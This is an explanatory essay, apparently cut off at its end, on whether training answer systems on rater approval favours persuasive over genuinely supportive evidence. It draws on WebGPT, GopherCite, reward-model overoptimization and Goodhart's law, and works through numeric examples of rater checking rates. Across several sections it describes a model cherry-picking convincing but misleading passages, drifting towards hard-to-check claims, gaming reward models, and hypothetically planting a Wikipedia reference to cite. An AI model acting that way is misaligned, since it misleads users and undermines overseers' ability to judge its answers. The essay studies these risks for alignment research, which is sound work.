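# Why training on rater approval of supported answers can favour persuasive evidence

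## How models are trained to give answers with evidence

Many AI systems that answer questions also show evidence, such as a quoted passage, a numbered citation or a link. Developers train them to do this. A language model writes an answer and attaches evidence, a *rater*, who may be a person or another model, judges how well the evidence supports the answer, and the training algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely. A *supported answer* is an answer together with its evidence, and *approval* is the rater's verdict that the evidence supports the answer well.

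People disagree about what a reward for rater approval favours, though they start from the same training procedure. One view is that it favours evidence that convinces the rater over evidence that would let the rater catch a mistake. Another is that raters mostly approve answers that the evidence really supports. A third is that the result depends mainly on whether an opponent, usually a second model, can show the rater evidence against the answer.

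### Why attach evidence at all

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, and readers can't detect the error from the wording alone. When OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web, it asked raters to judge how well sources supported an answer's claims rather than whether the claims were true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explain in *WebGPT* that claims can be technical, vague or partly a matter of opinion, and that assessing their truth often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Judging how well a given set of sources supports a claim is much easier. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for this narrower task, so raters agree more often and each rating provides more information.

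DeepMind's GopherCite followed, based on much the same reasoning. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) argue for exact quotations over links because the rater then has only a few sentences to read instead of a whole page.

It is easier for a rater to decide whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. But a passage can support a false claim, and the system under training chooses which passage the rater sees.

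### The training loop

WebGPT and GopherCite are no longer current, but both teams published detailed procedures that clearly show the parts of the training loop. The model being trained is the *policy*, which chooses both the answer and the evidence. The *evidence pool* is all the passages the policy could present for a given question.

The policy first gathers passages. WebGPT's policy did this in a text-only browser, with commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back and quote. Each time the policy quoted a passage, the software stored the extract with its page title and domain name. Browsing ended when the policy stopped it or reached a limit on actions or on the total length of the quotes. In GopherCite, the software sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gave the policy long stretches of the top results. WebGPT's policy could therefore influence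 what evidence it found by choosing its queries, while GopherCite's could only select from the results of a single search.

The policy then writes the answer. WebGPT received the question and its stored quotes again and wrote a paragraph-length answer citing those quotes. GopherCite produced a claim, a page title and one quotation as a single string, and DeepMind could constrain the output so that the quotation matched the source word for word. This constraint prevents invented quotes but not badly chosen ones.

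Neither base model could do these tasks reliably, so each team first taught its model the basics. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. DeepMind prompted its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with a few examples, asked contractors which of its answers were good, and fine-tuned it on roughly 5,000 of the good ones.

Raters then compare two supported answers to the same question and say which is better. OpenAI collected 21,548 such comparisons, nearly all on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. DeepMind's training set contained 33,242 rated pairs.

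Human ratings are too slow and expensive to score every output during training, so the developers train a *reward model* to predict them. It takes in a question and a supported answer and returns a number, r. In WebGPT, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. OpenAI used about 16,000 comparisons for this and kept the rest for testing. GopherCite's reward model also learned from pairwise choices, and it predicted whether raters would find a single answer both plausible and supported. DeepMind gave it only the quotation, not the surrounding document,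 because that was all the raters saw.

The last step is to optimize the policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Both teams also charged the policy for drifting away from its starting point. In outline, it maximizes the average of

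r − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

*Best-of-n*, the simpler method, samples n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It changes no parameters but requires extra computation for each question. OpenAI tried n = 4, 16 and 64, and best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning in its tests. Raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. GopherCite also used best-of-n, but based each candidate on one of the retrieved pages in turn, so the reward model's scores determined the source as well as the answer.

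DeepMind then sent outputs of the improved models back to the raters and ran the whole loop again, four times on short factual questions and twice more on longer explanations.

Training optimizes only the reward model's score, which is a proxy for rater approval, itself a proxy for how well the evidence supports the answer. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI added the KL penalty partly to limit "overoptimization" of the reward model, and Nakano and colleagues thought reinforcement learning was more prone to this than best-of-n. They also warned that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references.

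### What the raters saw and what the developers told them

Each WebGPT comparison of two answers took a rater about ten minutes. The rater read the question and the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy those references were, and marked how well each claim was supported. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall verdict, weighing unsupported information first. OpenAI did not require raters to do independent research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge.

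For most of the project, OpenAI made every step of this fairly demanding procedure except the final verdict optional in nine tasks out of ten, and used only the final verdict in training. Five contractors supplied about half of the project's data, which included the browsing demonstrations. Two raters who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time, so the human judgments were already quite noisy before any reward model was trained to imitate them.

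GopherCite's raters had much less to work with. They saw each answer beside its evidence, a quotation with the page title above it but no web address. DeepMind told them to use only what the app showed them and not to consult Google. It warned them that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model and might be "deliberately lying to you", but said that the quotations were always genuine and that raters should assume Wikipedia, the stated source, was correct.

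Raters could tick two boxes for each answer. *Plausible* meant that the answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply. *Supported* meant that the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to withhold this second tick if they knew the answer was false or needed extra information to be convinced, and irrelevant evidence did not count as support. An answer with both ticks ranked above an answer without them. If the ticks did not decide between two answers, raters could prefer the more helpful one, the more fluent one, or the one that would "make you read less", for which DeepMind's example was shorter evidence.

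The instructions' warning about lies and their rule on extra information both push raters towards withholding approval. But raters judge an answer by whether it convinces them, and they see only a single quotation chosen by the policy, with no way to look further. The preference for less reading also rewards the policy for leaving out context. In a separate evaluation against Reddit answers, which was not used for training, DeepMind explicitly listed "convincing answers are better" among the criteria.

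### Persuasive, checkable and verified

Suppose someone asks whether the pharmacy in town opens on Sundays, and the model says it does. The model could support this with a line from an old newspaper profile that praises the pharmacy for opening seven days a week. Most readers would find the line reassuring, even if the pharmacy had stopped opening on Sundays last spring. The line is *persuasive evidence*, meaning evidence that raises approval whether or not the answer is right.

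The policy could instead attach the pharmacy's phone number. This is *checkable evidence* because it lets the rater easily find out whether the answer is right, though the number alone doesn't prove it. The time, effort or money the rater needs to find out is the *checking cost*, which here is a call of about a minute. GopherCite's raters were confined to the app and could not have made the call, so a phone number would have earned the policy no reward.

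*Verified support* is a finding about the answer and its evidence together. An expert with ample time and full access to sources would look up the date of the newspaper profile, call the pharmacy, and then say whether the evidence supports the answer.

A passage can be both persuasive and checkable. For example, if a pharmacy's own website lists this week's Sunday hours above its phone number, the listing is convincing at a glance, and a reader can confirm it in a minute by calling. The disagreement is over which passages training favours when some of the available evidence is persuasive but not checkable.

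Raters sometimes approve answers without verified support. On one set of factual questions, they judged GopherCite's best answers plausible and supported 80% of the time, but they also gave both ratings to some odd answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues note that the raters' comments suggest they could see that such claims were false, and attribute the error partly to training data without such edge cases and partly to the task itself. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make wings grow, which leaves the system almost nothing to quote in support of a true answer.

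### Model graders and written rubrics

In the training recipes that developers published in 2025 and 2026, a model usually rates the answers. The models being trained are now often "deep research" agents, which search over many steps and write long cited reports, and people would be slow to compare such reports. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025), a grader model compared the output with the correct answer when a task had a known one. For more open-ended tasks, the grader used a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for that particular task. Such a grader is also a rater, and its verdicts serve as approval.

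*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes one open system in full. GPT-4.1 writes the rubrics using search results and the policy's recent answers. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the total of the positive weights. Weights can be negative, so if the policy starts copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation score, GPT-4.1 can add an item that penalizes copying.

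For the first 650 training steps, the policy also received a citation reward. Software split the answer into claims and joined the snippets that the policy had cited for each one. The grader then scored each claim's snippets for support (1 for full, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none) and relevance (1 or 0). The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a relevant snippet with partial support earns 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. As with GopherCite, this check uses passages that the policy selected. In a test that branched a single training run, performance was about the same with and without the citation reward. Shao and colleagues also found more generally that a higher reward in training did not always mean better scores on outside benchmarks.

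Other designs tie the evidence reward to a known answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic questions with short correct answers. A correct final answer gets a reward of 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many intermediate facts the cited pages support and link to that answer. A wrong final answer gets zero, however good its citations look. The software reads at most 20 cited addresses, so the model cannot gain by citing everything it finds. This works only when someone already knows the answer, which is seldom true of the questions people most want researched.

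Human judgment now enters the training process before the scoring stage. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people's preferences are used to train the model that writes the rubrics, and another model does the scoring. Some graders are further removed from human judgment. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader that was trained on a stronger model's scores and explanations and then supplied most of the reward.

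Model graders also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight of them on 624 pairs of claims and citations, some deliberately misleading, and found that cheap graders could compete with expensive ones but that the graders' error patterns differed substantially. A policy can learn to exploit such errors. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) addresses this with a two-part grader. An investigator gathers evidence from the record of the policy's actions and from their end result, and a separate verifier checks each finding against its source before the finding can count towards the verdict.

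## The argument that rater approval favours persuasive evidence

Human raters also make errors that a policy can exploit. One that matters especially for supported answers is approving a passage because it looks convincing, when a closer look would show that it doesn't support the answer. If raters do this often enough, training on their approval will teach the policy to present such passages, even when it could present better ones.

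### Early statements of the worry

The idea predates WebGPT and GopherCite. In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading him, with goals that are hard to measure, such as helping him figure out what's true. A system can learn to persuade by trial and error. To get Bob to vote for Alice, it can try different messages and send more of the ones that change his vote. There is no similar record of whether Bob came to understand the choice better, so trial and error can't teach the system to help him understand it. The first half of *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe that follows when machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure". Unlike verified support, rater approval is easy to measure in this sense.

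Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, looks at a closely related problem. An agent produces an action and an explanation, and its reward is the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. If a good explanation would lower the evaluation, the agent loses some of that reward by giving it. An informative passage that reveals a weakness in the answer also lowers approval, and WebGPT and GopherCite had no separate reward for informative evidence to offset the loss.

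Nakano and colleagues warned that their own training procedure could lead models to cherry-pick references they "expect labelers to find convincing", even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence as a whole. The researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. They also thought they saw early signs of it, because WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question.

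The evidence for those early signs is weak. OpenAI tested its three WebGPT models on ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, with one sceptical, one neutral and one affirming question on each. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened and the affirming one was why the government faked it. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though the sample of 60 questions was too small for a firm conclusion. But OpenAI found no clear effect of a question's slant on whether the answer endorsed the false belief. All three models refuted such beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models. The test also did not include a model from before reward training for comparison, so any slant in the answers could have come from GPT-3 itself or from the results of slanted search queries.

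Menick and colleagues gave a more concrete example, in which a system cites a study that seems convincing to someone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate the result. The system may quote the study's finding accurately, but GopherCite's raters had no way to see the other documents that would reveal the problem. Menick and colleagues count contested questions as a special case, in which the system presents one view as though everyone accepted it. Both teams suggested training an opponent to look for evidence on the other side.

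### The premises and what follows from them

These remarks are short, and neither team set out the reasoning in full. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Apart from the charge for drifting away from the starting model, the policy's reward depends only on approval, or on a reward model's prediction of approval.
2. Approval depends on how the evidence looks as well as on what it shows. Confident wording, a familiar source or a close match with the answer's phrasing can all raise it.
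3. Raters check only some of the time.
4. For many questions, the evidence pool contains several passages that the policy could present, and the most convincing one is sometimes not the one that best supports the answer.
5. Optimization makes the policy produce more of whatever earns approval, regardless of why it earned it.

When a convincing passage earns more approval on average than one that supports the answer better, training will therefore make the policy present the convincing passage more often. This doesn't imply that most cited evidence is misleading or that most answers are wrong. The conclusion still holds, but matters little, if the most convincing passage is nearly always the best one too.

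The premises about the role of approval in the reward and the effect of optimization follow directly from the training loop, although a policy can only learn to prefer passages that it sometimes tries. The other three premises are about raters and evidence, and they could be false or only weakly true.

There is some evidence that presentation affects raters' judgments. When GopherCite's raters compared its answers with Reddit answers, Menick and colleagues found that the raters' preferences often followed an answer's structure rather than its content. This is partly reasonable, since one rater commented that the two answers sometimes gave nearly the same information in different words, and structure is a fair way to choose between such answers. It is more worrying that OpenAI's raters found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. Nakano and colleagues say that WebGPT's remaining errors of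 this kind were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, which a rater who skims the quote will miss.

A model limited to trusted sources still chooses which passages to use. Menick and colleagues report that their models could select misleading evidence even from authoritative collections, and note that Wikipedia also contains errors and biases.

The argument does not assume that the policy intends to deceive anyone. Best-of-n is the clearest example, because it leaves the policy unchanged and the policy need not contain any model of the rater. If the reward model scores convincing passages higher, the answers that reach the user will still contain more of them.

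Reinforcement learning does change the policy, but it strengthens whatever happens to score well and doesn't need intent either. Nakano and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a model with access to web forms edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. They thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever stumbled on it, even if no human demonstrator had done it. (They judged the actual risk very low, because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links.)

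A policy that modelled its raters and set out to manipulate them would be a further problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats active manipulation of the reward model as a separate mechanism that its experiments were not expected to capture because the models were too weak. The paper warns that its measured trends may break down once models can do this. The five premises apply to both weak and strong models.

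### How much checking is enough

The premise that raters only sometimes check does not specify how much checking would reverse the result. An invented example can be used to work this out.

Suppose a policy answers questions about shops' opening hours and can attach one of two passages. Passage B is a sentence from an old newspaper profile, like the one about the pharmacy. Passage C is a bare row from the shop's own timetable. Raters who don't check approve B 90% of the time, because it reads well, and C only 60% of the time. Raters who do check often find that the profile is years out of date, so they approve B only 30% of the time. They usually find that the timetable is correct, so they approve C 90% of the time.

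If a rater checks with probability q, average approval is

B: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q

C: 0.6(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.6 + 0.3q

B therefore earns more approval whenever q is below 1/3.

| Probability of checking | Approval of B | Approval of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 84% | 63% |
| 33⅓% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 90% |

A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn the average approval, because its input doesn't show which raters checked. Raters who check lower B's average, but at a checking rate of 30%, B still has 72% approval against 69% for C. Best-of-n with an accurate reward model would then pick B every time both appeared among the candidates, even though B leads by only three points.

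The same reasoning works for any two passages. Let U be B's advantage in approval among raters who don't check, and let K be C's advantage among raters who do. B wins when

(1 − q) × U > q × K

which rearranges to

q < U / (U + K)

The threshold is B's unchecked advantage divided by the sum of that advantage and C's checked advantage. In the example it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 1/3. The formula assumes both advantages are positive. B never wins if C looks at least as good at a glance and does better when checked.

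Making good evidence easier to appreciate can help as much as more checking. If a clearer layout raised the timetable's unchecked approval from 60% to 80%, B's unchecked advantage would shrink to 0.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. Checking one answer in five would then be enough to favour C, which it was not before.

The result also depends on what a check can reveal. In the failed-replications case, a rater could reread the quotation and find nothing wrong. If raters check only by rereading, and rereading doesn't change their approval of either passage, B wins even when every rater checks. Neither WebGPT nor GopherCite required raters to look beyond the evidence they were shown. For faults that show up only outside the quoted text, q was therefore close to zero in both projects, and almost any unchecked advantage would have been enough for a passage like B to win.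 Careful reading could still catch other faults, such as an answer that misstates its own quotation, and WebGPT's raters spent long enough on each comparison to do some careful reading.

So far the example has used one checking rate for both passages. Real raters may check some passages more than others, which can make the average rate misleading. Suppose they check B only 10% of the time, because it seems to settle the matter, and C 70% of the time, because a bare row of numbers makes them wonder. If they see each passage equally often, they check 40% of the time on average, which is above the threshold of 1/3. Yet B still gets higher approval, at 84% against 81% for C. A check lowers B's approval by 60 percentage points and raises C's by only 30, so checks have the larger effect on the passage that raters are less likely to check.

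Developers might instead increase the penalty for failing a check. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, and quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that punishment must be heavier when it is less certain. Suppose approval earns one point, the policy loses P points for each failed check, and B fails 70% of its checks while C fails 10%. If q is the probability that raters check, the two passages earn the same reward when P = 0.5/q − 1.5. Any penalty above 3.5 points would therefore favour C if raters checked 10% of the time, but the penalty would have to exceed 48.5 points if they checked 1% of the time.

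To apply penalties this large, the training system has to identify which verdicts followed a real check. Wrongly failing a good passage also penalises the policy as much as a deserved failure does. WebGPT's training data could not have supported such a penalty, because OpenAI merged "much better" with "better" in the verdicts it trained on. If a rater discovered a seriously misleading reference, the resulting verdict counted for no more than a mild preference.

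### Three different things the argument may claim

People can mean several things when they say that approval favours persuasive evidence, and the assumptions they need are not the same.

The most modest claim is that the policy picks worse passages for right answers. For example, it may correctly answer that a shop is open on Sunday but cite the old profile instead of the current timetable. This can happen only if the pool contains at least two passages for the same answer and raters rank them differently from an expert. The answer can be as accurate as before, but readers are less able to tell it from a wrong one, since a policy with this habit would attach similar-looking evidence to both. Nakano and colleagues had a related concern that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

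A more serious claim is that the policy picks wrong answers that are easy to defend. For this to happen, the policy must also have a choice of answers, some wrong answer must come with a convincing passage, the right answer must have only a weak passage or none, and the rater must not already know the truth. A right answer is especially likely to lack a strong passage when it is a negative claim. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which a quotation could support only by listing every president's occupations.

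GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to tempt people into repeating misconceptions, show a large gap between support and truth. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. The Red Bull answer came from this set, as did the answer that firemen burn houses containing controversial books. Raters approved the second answer based on a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

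This doesn't show that selecting for approval made the answers worse. The original Gopher model, answering without evidence, was truthful and informative 21.2% of the time, practically the same rate as GopherCite. Gopher scored higher on truthfulness alone, 31.0% against 22.4%, but the difference came from true answers that gave no information, which GopherCite almost never produced. WebGPT, whose raters had instructions to consider whether sources were trustworthy, gave more truthful answers on the same benchmark than the GPT-3 models it started from. Raters can therefore approve wrong answers, but these comparisons don't establish that training on approval made wrong answers more common. Establishing that would take an experiment that compares the same model before and after training and measures how often raters approve its wrong answers.

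Training may change the answer as well as the evidence. In WebGPT's reinforcement learning, writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, though it involved far fewer steps. OpenAI therefore added 15 answer-writing episodes after each full episode, all with the same stored quotes. In these, the policy could earn more reward only by changing what it wrote and which quotes it cited.

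The third claim is that the policy moves towards claims that take more work to check. For this to happen, the policy needs some freedom over what to assert, which it has in a long report but mostly lacks when answering a question about a date. Raters must also check less often, or less well, when checking takes more work. Suppose raters check a claim half the time if it takes a minute and 5% of the time if it takes an hour. A weak claim with B's approval rates gets 60% approval if it takes a minute to check and 87% if it takes an hour, so the policy gains 27 points by choosing a weak claim that takes an hour to check.

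A strong claim, by contrast, earns more approval when it is easy to check, because a check usually supports it. With C's approval rates, it earns 75% approval when checking is easy and 61.5% when checking is hard. So the incentive to favour hard-to-check claims applies to claims that would tend to fail a check. A policy that could nearly always find well-supported claims would earn more approval by making them easy to verify.

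Being hard to check is not enough by itself to win a claim approval. Menick and colleagues mention the statistical claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Checking this by hand would take a very long time, but no short quotation supports it, so a rater following GopherCite's instructions should reject it. Claims benefit when they have a convincing supporting passage but would take a lot of work to investigate. A rater who withheld approval whenever a check would take too much work would remove the incentive, but would also reject many true answers.

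### When persuasion gains and support also improves

Even if training favours persuasive passages, the answers may end up better supported than they were, depending on what evidence the policy presented before training.

Suppose the opening-hours policy also has access to passage A, which mentions the shop but doesn't give its hours. Raters approve A 10% of the time, and it never has verified support. For B and C, assume that an expert would reach the same verdicts as a rater who checks, so B has verified support 30% of the time and C 90%. Raters check one answer in ten.

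An untrained policy that presents A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each has verified support for 24% of its answers. Training moves it to B, which has the highest approval, and verified support rises to 30%. The training has favoured persuasion while also improving real support. But approval rises much more, from about 35% to 84%, so the *approval gap*, the share of answers approved minus the share with verified support, grows from 11 percentage points to 54.

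Now suppose the untrained policy was better and already presented C 60% of the time, with A and B at 20% each. It starts with verified support for 60% of its answers, and the same training lowers that to 30%. In both cases, always choosing C would have given 90%. Whether training looks like a success or a failure therefore depends on the untrained policy used for comparison, even though the trained policy falls short of the best available evidence by the same large amount in both cases.

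Work on Goodhart's law makes the same distinction more generally. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with a measure that equals the true goal plus random noise. Choosing the cases with the highest scores selects for noise as well as for the goal, so the chosen cases are better than average but not as good as their scores suggest. If the look of a passage is like this noise and varies independently of its support, then choosing passages by approval will improve both, but raters will overestimate how well supported the chosen passages are.

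The problem is worse when the policy can make an answer look better supported without changing its support. Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who influence a measure through another of its causes, one that nobody had been watching or that had stayed constant until then. They illustrate this with a story from colonial India, possibly only a legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example closer to supported answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, so a reward model learns to reward length. Optimization then produces longer answers that score higher but are no better, although their support has not fallen.

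Support falls only when the policy gives some of it up for appearance, as it does when it replaces C with B. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "weak" when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal and "strong" when it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal, that is, on how common very large discrepancies are. Long tails make harm more likely. For cited evidence, this means that a pool in which most passages look slightly better than they are is less dangerous than one in which a few look enormously better, because heavy optimization will tend to find those few.

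## The argument that rater approval mostly tracks real support

When the most convincing passage in the evidence pool is also the best one, a policy trained to maximise approval will show readers the best evidence available. People who trust approval as a training signal think most questions are like this. They accept that raters make mistakes and that training exploits some of them, but they expect the mistakes to be too rare or too small to change which passages are usually chosen. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind made so strong a claim, and both teams warned about cherry-picked evidence, but their reasons for training on raters' judgments make up much of the argument.

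### Why convincing passages are often good ones

Someone who wants to know whether a shop opens on Sundays will look for a passage that names the shop and the day, has a recent date and comes from a source likely to have the right hours. These features make a passage convincing because they usually make it reliable. In the earlier example, raters who didn't check could prefer the old newspaper profile to the shop's timetable only because the profile looked better. So the disagreement is largely about how often a worse passage looks better at a glance.

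Menick and colleagues at DeepMind paired the correct answers to factual questions with evidence of varying quality. When the evidence was a paragraph that a human annotator had picked because it contained the answer, raters found the result plausible and supported 83.5% of the time. That fell to 51.3% for the Wikipedia sentence whose words best matched the question and answer, 19.1% for the article's first sentence, and 3.5% for a random sentence. The answers were the same throughout, so raters were clearly responding to the evidence and didn't approve an answer just because it sounded right.

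The word-matching result is the most useful of these because it shows how often raters approve sentences that software picked purely for surface resemblance to the answer. Some of those sentences presumably did support the answer, yet raters approved them much less often than the annotators' paragraphs. The paragraphs were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. But sharing words with an answer is a crude way to be convincing. Training pushes a policy towards whatever raters approve, and the comparison included no passages chosen to convince raters without supporting the answer.

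Developers can also rule out fabricated evidence, the worst kind of misleading evidence. After brief fine-tuning, DeepMind's largest model quoted its sources exactly about 75% of the time without help, and the constraint on its output made the remaining quotations exact. WebGPT's software added a quotation to the references only if it could find the text on the current page. These checks limit the policy to quoting text that exists on the web, so it can't use its writing skill to invent a more convincing quotation.

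Raters answer a narrow question, whether the evidence supports the claim, and this should also make their ratings more accurate and consistent. Nakano and colleagues found that their raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. If the raters had regularly fallen for something that the researchers saw through, they should have agreed less with the researchers than with one another. This is somewhat reassuring about the raters' competence, but the researchers were doing the same task, so both groups could have missed an important page if the policy had left it out.

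Disagreement between raters is less harmful than it looks if it has no consistent direction. Suppose raters pick the worse of two passages 30% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the passages. The better passage still wins 70% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on enough of them will learn to score it higher. Random errors make training slower and more expensive, but only errors that repeatedly favour the same kind of passage train the policy to choose that kind over better ones.

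Fresh ratings can also correct some of those errors. Suppose the reward model overrates passages from pages with impressive titles, and the policy learns to quote them whether or not they are relevant. If the developers send the new answers to raters, as DeepMind did in each round, the raters will mark many of them down, and the next reward model will stop rewarding irrelevant quotes from such pages. Nakano and colleagues offer a related explanation for why best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning in their project. Most of the answers that raters had compared came from the imitation-trained model or from best-of-n, so the reward model may have been less likely to overrate answers of that kind.

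This works for tricks that the reward model scores highly but raters reject. If raters can't see what is wrong with a passage, they will approve it in every round, and each new reward model will learn the same mistake from more data.

### Results from GopherCite and WebGPT

Raters scored the early systems highly. DeepMind tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and on 121 requests for explanations from the ELI5 forum. Three raters saw each answer, and the majority decided whether it was plausible and supported.

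| Share of answers that raters found plausible and supported | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the fine-tuned model, no reward model | 50% | 36% |
| Best system, using the reward model | 80% | 67% |
| Best system, declining about 30% of questions | 90% | 80% |

The samples were small, and the figures for the best systems have margins of error of about six or seven percentage points, but the improvement from the first row to the second is far larger. For the last row, DeepMind made the system reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. This worked better than relying on the probability that the language model assigned to the answer, so the reward model had learned something useful about which answers raters would reject.

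Raters also rejected some answers that a careless reader might have accepted. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave an exact date in March 1977 and quoted lines from the poem about closed shops and silent streets. The lines contained no date, and the raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported.

Still, every figure in the table is an approval rate. Training on approval raised approval, as expected, but these figures can't show whether verified support rose too. On TruthfulQA, where DeepMind measured truth separately, the approval rate was high but the rate of true answers was low.

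WebGPT's results are better evidence for the optimistic view because some of them measured truth directly. On TruthfulQA, the largest model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The GPT-3 models that WebGPT was trained from scored lower on both measures with either of two standard prompts. The share of answers that were both true and informative also rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for GPT-3.

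The 54% matters more because the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true. With one of the benchmark's prompts, the largest GPT-3 model gave that reply to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer and still scored higher on truth.

It is hard to say how much of WebGPT's gain in truthfulness over GPT-3 came from training on approval. Unlike GPT-3, WebGPT had access to the web, had learned from people's browsing, and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Any of these could have made it more truthful. Nakano and colleagues think the main cause was an incentive to prefer reliable sources, which they attribute to both their instructions and Bing's filtering of search results. But WebGPT also quoted some very unreliable sources. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish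 come true. The researchers suspected that the questions were too unlike the ones in training, and suggested adding harder questions to the training data. People who trust approval usually reply this way, treating such failures as gaps that more and better ratings can fill.

Another of OpenAI's tests reduced the influence of the evidence on the raters. The researchers stripped the citations and references from WebGPT's answers and had new contractors compare them with the top-voted answers on Reddit. The contractors had never seen the detailed instructions and were told to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. If selection for approval had mostly produced answers that looked good only beside their hand-picked quotations, WebGPT should have done poorly on this test. The Reddit answers were fairly easy to beat, though, since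 many questions on the forum attract only a few quick replies, and the test didn't compare WebGPT with a version that didn't use the reward model.

DR Tulu, which used a model grader, offers little evidence for either side, because its citation reward made hardly any difference to its performance.

### How a sceptical rater can force disclosure

Many worries about cherry-picking concern evidence that the rater never sees. A rater can't find this evidence by reading more carefully, but can still react to the fact that something is missing. Two 1981 economics papers show that this reaction can be surprisingly powerful.

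Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box contains at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it contains exactly six, because if it held more, he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty.

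The same reasoning applies to a policy that leaves out an inconvenient detail. Suppose a policy always finds one web page that lists a shop's Sunday hours. The policy can show the page's date or crop it out, but can't change it. Shops change their hours, so the listing is right 90% of the time if it is new, 70% if it is a year old, 50% at two years, 30% at three and 10% at four. All five ages are equally common. The rater knows all this, and the policy's reward is the rater's estimate of the chance that the listing is right.

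If the policy never showed a date, the rater's estimate would be the average, 50%. A policy holding a new or year-old listing could then do better by showing its date. Once it does, an undated listing must be at least two years old, so the rater's estimate for undated listings falls to 30%. That makes it worthwhile to show a two-year-old date too, and so on:

| Ages that the policy leaves undated | Rater's estimate for an undated listing | Ages that gain from showing the date |
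|---|---|---|
| All five | 50% | New, one year |
| Two, three and four years | 30% | Two years |
| Three and four years | 20% | Three years |
| Four years | 10% | None |

In the end, only the oldest listing might go undated, and the rater knows that a missing date means the listing is the oldest. The policy therefore gains nothing by hiding dates. Economists call this process unravelling.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a general version for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that sells less than full disclosure would. But buyers who reason correctly can't overestimate the product on average, so if some salesmen sold more than they would by revealing everything, others would have to sell less. Since none would choose to sell less, every salesman sells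 exactly as much as he would under full disclosure.

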